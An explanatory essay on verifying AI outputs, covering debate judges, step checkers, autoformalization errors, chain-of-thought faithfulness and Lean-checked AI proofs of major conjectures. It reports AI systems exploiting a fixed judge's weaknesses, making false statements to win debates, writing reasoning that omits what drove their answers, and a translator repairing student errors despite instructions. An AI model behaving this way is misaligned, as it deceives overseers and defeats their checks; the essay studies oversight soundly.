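These percentages are extrapolations for particular games and don't apply to oversight in general. The calculation treats the steps as independent. The opposing models were deceptive only because they were prompted to be.

### Whether judges find the actual flaw

A judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. To detect this, researchers need solutions in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of such solutions.

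| Dataset | Material | Source of the flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | 95 questions, mostly in mathematics and science | GPT-4 inserted errors, and people reviewed them |
| Adversarial MedQA | 319 medical questions | GPT-4's own answers, 80% of them wrong by the official key |
| CELS | 452 arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban | models argued for both answers, and experts marked each sentence |
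| GPQA Diamond Plus | 191 advanced science questions | GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and experts made most of them subtler |
| Python650 | 648 programming problems | GPT-4 inserted bugs, and test cases confirmed them |

For the flawed half of Python650, Recchia and colleagues kept only bugs that GPT-4 had failed to notice when asked to look for them. They then tested the error-finding ability of five models from late 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Performance varied widely between models and subjects, and on some tasks the experts did better than every model. Current models are much stronger, so those scores are a poor guide to what a critic can find today.

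Building the datasets also showed how hard it is to establish the right answer. Two clinicians with internet access reviewed each medical question, typically for about half an hour, and on 97 of the 319 questions neither chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of their results. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the June 2026 follow-up to Elasky's work, also reports that machine-generated labels were wrong so often that the researchers abandoned three datasets.

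Reviewers of Python650 also read GPT-4's arguments for the correct verdict on each program and found problems in 323 of the 648. Scoring only the verdicts would have counted all 323 as successes.

### How the experiments differ from the theorems

The error bounds for interactive proofs hold against every possible prover, but an experiment measures errors only against the provers it tests. Some of Kirchner's verifiers, with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, withstood three kinds of attack for 8,000 training steps after the first round. That is a good sign, but a longer or different attack might still succeed.

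In most experiments, the judge also has a different job than in the formal protocols. It reads everything and decides who is right, whereas the protocols require only a few human judgments. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the judge had to say whether the final answer was correct, even if it had found a mistake in the reasoning. It might then have had to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Results from such experiments therefore neither confirm nor refute the theorems about debate.

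Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with access to the true answers, to test whether a side that knows the correct answer can play well, as the theorems require. The critic learned to recognize wrong solutions accurately. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent. So a critic could know the correct answer and still fail to convince the judge. A critic trained to win also sometimes made false statements.

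All of these studies also use questions whose answers somebody already knows, so none tests a judge on an inference that no available expert could check. Carro's participants lacked expertise that other people have, and Kirchner's contractors could have checked the grade-school math given more than 45 seconds. Machine-checked proofs could extend the experiments to mathematical questions that no person could settle, because a program can confirm the answers. But anyone who has such a proof can run the checker and doesn't need the judge. To be useful, the results would have to carry over to claims without such proofs, and Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder for a judge to detect in those claims than in mathematics.

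## Can a language model's written reasoning be checked step by step?

Most current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text known as a chain of thought. The text moves from premises to a conclusion in steps, so a verifier might hope to check it like a proof. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, give an example about whether a boy named Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. In outline, it runs:

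1. Charlie, born in 2005, lives with Bob, his parent.
2. In 2023 Charlie is 18 at most.
3. Any child aged 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies.
4. So Charlie qualifies.

The reasoning is fine, but it isn't yet a proof. Step 2 depends on the unstated premise that nobody's age exceeds the current year minus their birth year. Step 3 uses a narrower rule than the actual benefit rule, which covers children under 21, and the reader has to notice the difference. No rule determines how much a single step may do, so the model could have gone straight from step 1 to step 4, and many readers wouldn't have minded.

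Ordinary text also doesn't specify its rules of inference. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) uses a benchmark in which a claim counts as false if it doesn't follow from the stated facts. In the classical logic of the proof assistant Lean, such a claim is undecided. On a sample of 187 questions, Lean's results matched 99.0% of the "true" labels but only 36.6% of the "false" ones. The mismatches came from this difference in rules rather than from reasoning errors.

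One remedy is to make the model write in a stricter form. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), each step that a model writes lists the premises it uses, one new formula, and the inference rule that connects them. This is close to a proof, and a program can check it. But most reasoning that people want to check isn't in this form, so the checker is usually a person or another language model, and both make mistakes.

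### The arithmetic of an imperfect step checker

If a checker wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, a correct 100-step argument passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 95% of such arguments to pass, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.05% per step.

The chance of missing a given error, by contrast, doesn't grow with the argument's length. If the checker catches a bad step 90% of the time, it will miss the only bad step in an argument 10% of the time, whether the argument has ten steps or ten thousand. The table combines both kinds of error.

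| Steps | Correct argument passes | Argument with one bad step passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 3.7% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.07% |

The figures in the last column are below 10% only because the verifier sometimes rejects a faulty argument by wrongly flagging one of its good steps. At every length, a correct argument is about ten times as likely to pass as a faulty one. Passing is therefore useful evidence that an argument is correct, but if nine in ten submitted arguments are faulty, nearly half of those that pass are faulty too.

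A model that misreads a step once will probably misread it again, so checking each step three times and taking the majority would probably help less than it would if the errors were independent. With independent errors, false alarms would fall to 0.03% per step and missed errors to 2.8%, and 97% of correct 100-step arguments would pass. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) takes another approach to false alarms. One model splits a proof into modules with their own premises and conclusions, another checks each module, and a third decides which objections are serious and which concern typos or harmless ambiguities.

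All these figures apply only when the prover submits one argument and doesn't know what the checker misses. A prover that can try 22 different faulty arguments, each with a 10% chance of escaping detection, has a 90% chance of getting at least one past the checker. A prover that has learned which errors the checker overlooks needs only one attempt. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the solver learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses when it was trained against a fixed judge.

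### What a checker can learn from examples

Since nobody can write down all the rules of ordinary reasoning, developers usually train the checker on examples. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calculate how many examples this takes. They assume a list H of candidate verifiers that contains a perfect one. The learner sees arguments labeled either as correct or with the position of the first faulty step, and picks any candidate that agrees with every label. To be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new arguments, with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs

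(1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

examples. With a million candidates and both ε and δ at 1%, that is 1,842. A candidate that errs on more than 1% of arguments has less than a one in 100 million chance of agreeing with that many labels, so probably none of the million bad candidates survives. The error rate here is for whole arguments, so it doesn't build up with length.

However, the guarantee covers only arguments drawn from the same source as the training examples. If the checker flags step 7 as wrong and the model receives that feedback, the model will rewrite the step until a version passes. The feedback therefore leads the model to produce arguments that no longer resemble the training examples.

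Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a verifier that rejects every faulty argument on most problems, including arguments unlike any it has seen. If each problem has only a few correct arguments and the learner sees them all, the number of examples given by the formula above is still enough. The learner can also tell from the correct arguments what to reject, since any departure from them counts as faulty. As a result, the verifier rejects valid reasoning that wasn't among the arguments it was shown.

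When each problem has exactly one approved argument, such a verifier can also find it by testing possible first steps until it accepts one, then possible second steps, and so on. Checking is then no easier than generating, because the verifier has to recognize which steps lead to the approved solution as well as which are valid.

Learning requires far more examples when a problem has many correct arguments and the learner sees only one, chosen at random. Suppose all possible arguments fall into a million groups, and every argument in one unknown group is faulty. A correct example rules out only its own group. After 250,000 examples, at least 750,000 groups could still be the faulty one. A verifier that accepts half of the correct arguments must accept many from those groups, so it has at least a one-in-three chance of accepting arguments from the faulty group.

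Some sets of candidates require fewer examples. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of reasoning step, and each candidate allows some of them and forbids the rest. That makes about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only with the number of kinds of step, because the learner can accept just the kinds it has seen in correct arguments. Fixed rules of inference make proofs easy to check for much the same reason.

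### Trading missed errors against false alarms

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps learning while it is in use. Arguments may arrive in any order and may depend on its earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert identifies the first faulty step, if there is one. The verifier makes a soundness mistake if it lets that step pass, and a completeness mistake if it flags a correct step before reaching the faulty one.

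A verifier that treats both mistakes alike needs to make only about log |H| of them before it has learned the rules. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake may need |H| − 1. Allowing even one soundness mistake changes this dramatically, as the paper's bound for a million candidates shows:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
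| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

In the example with a million groups, the verifier can do better than this bound. It can accept everything until it accepts something faulty, and the expert's correction then identifies the faulty group. The verifier has then learned the rule after one mistake.

Allowing one soundness mistake may be a good tradeoff when the system is solving homework problems, but a very bad one when it is deciding whether a reactor design is safe. The method also needs an expert who can find the first faulty step. For reasoning beyond any expert's ability, developers would have to train the verifier on easier problems and hope that what it learned carries over to harder ones. These theorems don't cover that kind of generalization.

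A good step checker can also improve the reasoning. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a correct 20-step argument about once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker rejects each bad step before the model continues, the model needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total. *Verify to Amplify* proves a version of this for learned, imperfect checkers. The rate of incorrect finished arguments then depends on the checker's soundness mistakes, where it accepts a step that is wrong.

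### When to pay for a stronger check

Developers often have two checkers, a cheap but unreliable one, such as a model that scores answers, and an expensive but trusted one, such as an expert. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when to use the expensive one. The cheap check gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The score is calibrated if it matches the share of answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers scoring 0.8 are correct, for example. With a calibrated score, the best policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and use the expensive check for the rest.

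The thresholds follow from the losses assigned to each outcome, say 1 for running the expensive check, 10 for accepting a wrong answer, and 5 for rejecting a correct one. Accepting has an expected loss of 10(1 − W), which is below 1 only if W is above 0.9. Rejecting has an expected loss of 5W, which is below 1 only if W is below 0.2. Calibration alone isn't enough to avoid expensive checks. If half of all answers are correct, a checker that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but every answer still needs the expensive check.

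The scores may not be calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm adjusts the thresholds as results come in. It also randomly sends some answers with very high or low scores to the strong check. Without these audits, the weak checker could keep giving wrong answers high scores, and they would be accepted without anyone finding out.

The algorithm keeps both error rates near chosen targets for any sequence of questions, even if later questions depend on earlier verdicts. But with 10,000 wrong answers in the stream, audits of one in ten confident cases, and 95% confidence, the proven upper limit on the rate of wrong acceptances is more than nine percentage points above the target.

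The experiments came much closer to their targets than that. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong checker gave 44.2% accuracy and took 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The mixed policy reached 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks, and the weak checker alone reached 33.6%. The policy saved fewer strong checks on the hardest math problems, where the weak checker's scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy with 2.8.

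This suits a developer who wants fewer mistakes overall better than one who faces an adversary, because the guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that get accepted. A prover could keep that share low by making many obvious mistakes on unimportant questions, and still have a well-disguised false answer accepted on an important one. The policy also requires a resource-intensive check that is itself correct.

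### Translating the steps into logic

Another approach is to translate each step into a formal language and let a program check whether it follows. VeriCoT uses a language model as the translator and a solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be true together, as the checker. It handles each step of a chain of thought as follows:

1. Translate the step into a formula, adding new vocabulary if necessary.
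2. Ask the solver whether the formula contradicts what is already established. If so, report a contradiction.
3. Ask the solver whether the formula follows from what is already established. If so, accept the step.
4. Otherwise, have the language model propose missing premises from the source document or common sense, translate them, and test whether the step now follows. If it doesn't, report the step as ungrounded.

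In Charlie's case, step 2 fails until the model supplies the premise about ages and birth years. Feng and colleagues tested the method on chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with these results.

| | Logic puzzles | Biomedical questions | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Chains that passed with no search for missing premises | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
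| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Correct answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |

A chain passes only if every step translates, so at least 45% of the logic chains and 15% of the tax chains were translatable. The true shares are higher, because chains most often failed on an ungrounded step rather than an untranslatable one. The second row shows how much the model had left unstated. The accuracy figures measure final answers, so they don't establish that the accepted steps were valid. On biomedical questions, passing was associated with only about three percentage points more accuracy, and three-quarters of the chains didn't pass.

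When the model could revise its reasoning in response to the errors, the share of logic chains that passed rose to 60.1%, but accuracy among them fell to 90.1%. Both figures rose on the biomedical questions, so the results don't show that the model generally games the checker.

A language model supplies the missing premises, and a solver doesn't check whether they are true. A second model, used as a judge, rejected about one in six of the common-sense premises in the tax cases. Still, making premises explicit helps a weak verifier. Someone who couldn't follow a long derivation may be able to judge whether a person's age can exceed the current year minus their birth year.

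Formal evidence can also help locate errors in mathematical proofs. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked systems to find the first wrong step in GPT-4o's proofs for 350 olympiad problems, or to confirm that there was none. GPT-5.4 was right 72.3% of the time by itself, and 81.4% of the time with a procedure that split the proofs into smaller steps and tested the suspicious ones in Lean.

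Splitting the reasoning into smaller steps matters because a strong prover can miss errors within a larger one. If a proof derives b from a, and then c from b, Lean may find its own proof that c follows from a, even though the original step from a to b was wrong. When the system worked with the original, larger steps, its accuracy fell to 60.9%.

### Errors that translation adds

Even the short example about Charlie shows how easily a formula can differ from what its author meant. Feng and colleagues write that if step 2 had given his age as "at most 15", their method would report a contradiction. But the premise they add gives only an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both statements. The solver would therefore classify the error as an ungrounded step rather than a contradiction.

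A mistranslation can cause a false alarm about a correct step or hide a flaw in a wrong one, as *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) points out. Hiding a flaw is more dangerous, and translators are especially prone to it. In *LeanSide* (2026), students who couldn't write Lean proofs wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and a system translated and checked the steps. It mistranslated 2% of the correct steps but 18% of the wrong ones.

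In 12 cases the student had made a small mistake, such as omitting a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean couldn't process the faulty formula, so the translator corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's mistakes. Lean could then approve a statement the student hadn't made. *Magenta* (2026) also forbids its translator to repair the argument it receives, but these cases suggest that an instruction alone isn't enough.

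The students could read a translation of each formula back into ordinary language, and they recognized 83% of the mistranslations that experts had identified. Most of the ones they missed had a green mark beside them, because the system had proved the mistranslated formula. The system also rejected 4% of the correct steps that it had translated accurately. If such errors were independent, a correct eight-step proof would pass only 72% of the time.

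A solver can't detect a mistranslation from its own verdict. For *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) collected 950 translations of 197 problems. In 260 of the translations, the formula ran and gave the expected verdict but wasn't equivalent to the reference translation. For example, reversing a "greater than" sign may leave a set of conditions satisfiable while changing what they require. This share depends on how the researchers assembled the benchmark, so it doesn't indicate how often translators fail in practice.

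They also trained a language model to recognize these mismatches, given the original problem and the formula. On one set of translations, it ranked a good translation above a bad one 95% of the time, compared with 58% for a method that translated the formula back into words and 50% for guessing.

Such a check on meaning is necessary, but it reintroduces a learned judge with no proof of soundness. Wang and colleagues used one to decide which Lean results to count. Without it, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4's accuracy without Lean, so formal results about the wrong statements had canceled the benefit of using Lean. But experts who reviewed 135 of the Lean statements found 20 that didn't match the original claims, and the judge had accepted 13 of them. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, calls checking the meaning of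 translations an open challenge.

### A valid argument may not be how the model reached its answer

All these methods examine the text a model has written. As with any proof, it doesn't matter how the model found the steps. If Charlie's case passes and its premises are true, he qualifies, even if the model guessed "yes" and then wrote steps to support that answer.

People also read chains of thought to find out how a model reached its answer, or whether it is pursuing some aim it shouldn't have. For that purpose the text must be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Checking whether an argument is valid doesn't show whether it is faithful, because a model can write a valid argument that it didn't use to reach its answer, or accurately record bad reasoning.

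Researchers have found unfaithful reasoning by changing something that influences a model's answer and checking whether its written reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models tended to choose A for a new question and wrote explanations defending that choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found that newer reasoning models usually didn't mention a hint planted in a question when they used it to answer.

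Training can widen the gap between valid and faithful reasoning. Feng and colleagues trained a small model to prefer reasoning chains that passed their checker, and the share that passed rose by about four percentage points. This makes the model's arguments easier to verify, but the training rewards only the text, so a model could also improve by writing better justifications for answers it reached in some other way.

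In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning what the model is doing, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra. The statement concerns one model, but a company has little reason to report such a weakness in its flagship unless its tests showed it. A valid argument is just as good when it comes from Astra, but Astra's written reasoning is weaker evidence of how it made a decision, so an overseer who finds nothing suspicious there has less reason to be reassured.

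## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

These translation errors arise because a model reasons in ordinary language and another system then translates the reasoning into logic. If the prover writes the whole proof in a formal language, a program can check every step, and people only have to compare the formal claim with what they meant.

Proof assistants make this possible by giving people and AI systems an exact notation for definitions, statements and proofs. Much of the AI mathematics of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created at Microsoft in 2013 for proving that software has no bugs. De Moura recalls in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* that such a proof used to cost ten times as much as building the software. AI has made formal proofs far cheaper to write. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at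 Imperial College London, had a five-year project to put Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. According to de Moura, an AI system then did it in 11 days.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean divides the work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains. The elaborator, a large program, expands what the author wrote into a very simple formal language. The kernel, a small program, then checks the result step by step.

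The kernel treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "text" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Checking a proof is therefore much like checking that a function meant to return a number returns one.

The theorem below, that the square of an odd number is odd, is adapted from an example in de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026).

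```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem square_of_odd (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The theorem's statement comes before ":=", and the proof comes after it. The proof assumes that n is odd, takes the k for which n = 2k + 1, and gives 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for n². If n is 7, then k is 3, the new number is 24, and 49 = 2 × 24 + 1.

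The word "ring" calls a program that works out the algebra and produces a detailed proof of the equation. Nobody has to trust that program, because the kernel checks the proof and rejects it if it contains a mistake. The same goes for an AI system that writes the whole file.

Now suppose the author leaves out "2 *" in the definition.

```
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = k + 1

theorem square_of_odd (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
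  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exact ⟨k * k + 2 * k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The theorem has the same name and statement as before, and the kernel accepts this proof too. But "odd" now means "at least 1", so 4 counts as odd, and the proof shows only that the square of a positive whole number is positive. Someone who read the theorem without the definition would think Lean had confirmed the original claim.

Some of Lean's conventions can also mislead readers. Every function must have a value for every input of the right type, so Lean sets 1/0 to 0 and, for natural numbers, 3 − 5 to 0. A formula copied from a textbook may therefore mean something different in Lean.

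The author can also add axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and could even add the desired theorem as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard axioms.

A reader of a Lean proof relies on the kernel, the axioms, and the statement with its definitions, not on the author's honesty or ability. The kernel can have bugs, though. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) describes one, fixed in July 2026, that let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction.

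### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 16 years to finish the library. Alpöge himself described "presenting the world with a complete argument before having mastered" a large area of mathematics around it (Mint, 2026).

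One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They relied on four tests that Buzzard had published nine days earlier on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Is the formal statement correct?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
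4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

Alpöge didn't write the formal statement, which was already in Mathlib. In words, it reads: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean has to give it one. A number theorist can compare this statement with a textbook in a few minutes.

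People also need to check the definition of the zeta function. It comes from a project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which is evidence that the definitions are right, since a wrong one would probably have made a known theorem false or unprovable. They published the work in a journal in July 2025, 16 months before the proof.

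Anyone with enough computing power could compile Alpöge's library. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains that a Lean project records the exact versions of Lean and the libraries it uses so that other people can compile the same code. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library without errors and produced the same exported proof.

Compiling doesn't establish which theorem the code proves. Somewhere in 17 million lines, an author could redefine a symbol or give a different statement a familiar name. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two programs, comparator and the compare function of a checker called con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. With such a tool, people need to read only the short file. Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, describes a similar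 tool called SafeVerify, which checks one compiled file against the theorems stated in another.

Volunteers ran several independent checkers on the proof to test whether it was valid. Lean is also a programming language, so compiling a file can run code that its author has hidden there. The volunteers avoided this risk by checking an export, which lists the definitions and proof steps as data, with no code to run.

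Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published detailed results, including running times that HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports. The table combines them with the communities' statement.

| Checker | Language | Who wrote it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Lean's developers | accepted |
| nanoda | Rust | Chris Bailey | accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
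| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Joachim Breitner | accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche, directed by Breitner | accepted |
| lean4lean | Lean | Mario Carneiro | accepted, after Sutherland raised a computation limit for five files |

The times don't show which checker is faster, because the hardware may have differed. Xataka reports that the nanoda run used 80 threads, or parallel streams of computation. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland also found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

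Using several checkers helps because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another written by someone else in a different language, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Many checkers exist, and Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison, includes ones written in Haskell, C# and the typesetting language TeX.

Con-leche also comes with a proof of its own soundness. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that every set of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a proof of a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the soundness proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still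 have bugs, and con-ron reduces this risk because it uses a different compiler.

Claude thus wrote both the Riemann proof and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious problem if con-leche were the only checker. But the official kernel and nanoda, which Claude didn't write, also accepted the proof, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

An earlier case took much longer. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees was 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014.

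### A weaker theorem than the paper's

The two AI refutations of ETH, the conjecture about how long 3-SAT takes to solve, also came with Lean proofs. Novaknown reports that OpenAI's Lean theorem allows a slightly slower algorithm than its paper claims. OpenAI's documentation states this difference, and either running time is enough to refute ETH. OpenAI's machine-checked proof therefore covers the conclusion that ETH is false, but not the exact bound OpenAI announced.

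Anthropic's Lean proof covers its main theorem. But AI models wrote the proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the paper. When Anthropic published the work, it knew of no person who had checked the formal statement, although it had kept the file short so that readers could check it.

Such a comparison by AI models is weak evidence. The AI judge in Wang and colleagues' experiments missed most of the mismatches that experts found, and copies of one model may share a misunderstanding.

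Volunteers did some of the missing work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements but didn't compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that the Lean proofs measured running time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer, and that only an informal argument connected the two. On 6 November he reported machine checks that closed this gap for both companies, though some steps were still in prose. Claude agents had written the connecting proofs, using modified copies of the companies' files. Toledo adds that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one still rests on a reading of the definitions and has not been proved.

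No program can confirm what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis either, but many people had read that statement, which uses standard definitions. A formal version of ETH also has to define a computer, a step of computation and the size of a formula, and a mistake in any of these could make the theorem worthless. For example, computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a machine that can add, multiply and divide numbers of any length in a single step can solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps. A definition that accidentally allowed this would make ETH easy to refute, and the kernel would accept the refutation. There is no sign of such a mistake in either company's work, but finding one would take someone who knows both Lean and complexity theory.

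### A valid theorem with an unchecked paper

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI argues in its paper that a solution to the equations can blow up, or stop being smooth, after a finite time. The paper came with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines, which passed checkers that members of the Lean community had built. Superinteressante reports that mathematicians still disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question.

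A separate problem is that parts of the paper give different arguments from the Lean code, according to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026).

They first show how this can happen using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

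One of their examples from the Navier-Stokes paper is a lemma about undoing an operation N that combines derivatives of a function. To control the first m derivatives of the result, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function F, but the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The difference comes from a sum over frequencies k in two dimensions. Undoing N can multiply the part of F with frequency k by roughly 1 + |k|, so with four extra derivatives the terms shrink like (1 + |k|)^−3. Their sum is finite because, in two dimensions, any power greater than 2 is enough. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, so its terms shrink like (1 + |k|)^−4.

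The Lean proof assumes one more derivative than the printed lemma does, which is fine for F because F has derivatives of every order. But the extra assumption makes the Lean theorem weaker than the printed lemma, so the Lean check would not have exposed an error in the paper's argument for four derivatives.

The other example is a bound on a pressure term, which the paper uses to show that two solutions are identical. The Lean proof proves a different bound, which includes a quantity missing from the paper's formula, and uses different inequalities to do so. It also uses a simpler fact that follows directly from the definitions, where the paper cites a published theorem.

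Bastounis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how AI systems produce such proofs. The system revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards keeping to the paper's argument. If the paper contains an error, the system has to find another argument to succeed.

They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem holds, but the paper still needs ordinary peer review. Anyone who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas elsewhere can't assume that the machine check covers it.

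Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because the meaning of some texts depends on questions that no program can answer. This worst-case claim rules out a translator that is always right, but a mathematician can still check whether a particular lemma contains m + 4 or m + 5.

### An announced result that experts dispute

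On 26 October OpenAI announced a result about Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The official prize problem asks for a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, which rules out massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part.

OpenAI gave the proof to five outside physicists, who checked whether the theorem in about a million lines of Lean matched the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. Mint reports that they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page argument.

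This was a reasonable way to divide the work, because if a kernel has checked the proof, experts can judge what it establishes by concentrating on the statement, without following the argument. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem description, called the result a "very important milestone".

Critics accepted that a theorem had been proved but disputed OpenAI's description of it. They pointed out that the official description excludes one kind of existence proof, which uses a compactness argument to show that approximations to the theory have a limit but doesn't establish the limit's properties. They say OpenAI's proof is of this kind. For example, the numbers sin 1, sin 2, sin 3 and so on all lie between −1 and 1, so some selection of them must converge, but we can't tell from that alone what the limit is. In the same way, a theory that exists as a limit may lack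 the properties that physicists need.

They also objected to OpenAI's claim that related work included "completions of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles and forces, because the theory in that work has no Higgs field. Lean can't settle either dispute. Everyone could agree that the Lean theorem is true and still disagree about whether it solves half of a prize problem, because that problem is stated only in ordinary language.

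The physicists at first kept the 1,147-page argument private, then released it after criticism. By then the Lean code was public, and other groups had used AI agents to write explanations from it within hours. As with the Navier-Stokes paper, nothing guarantees that these explanations describe the proof Lean checked.

### Why the statement should come before the proof

When a computer handles the work that grows with the length of the proof, people's work grows only with the length of the statement and its unfamiliar definitions. The Riemann proof is by far the longest of these four, yet it took people the least effort to check. A proof can therefore be useful to a weak verifier even if it isn't short in any of the senses introduced earlier, as long as a computer can finish checking it. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples is another example.

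Formal proofs are much longer than ordinary ones. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow's blog Computational Complexity, calls the ratio of their lengths the de Bruijn factor, and a commenter there reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about computing machines. People can't read a proof that long, but the verifier needs only more computer time to check it.

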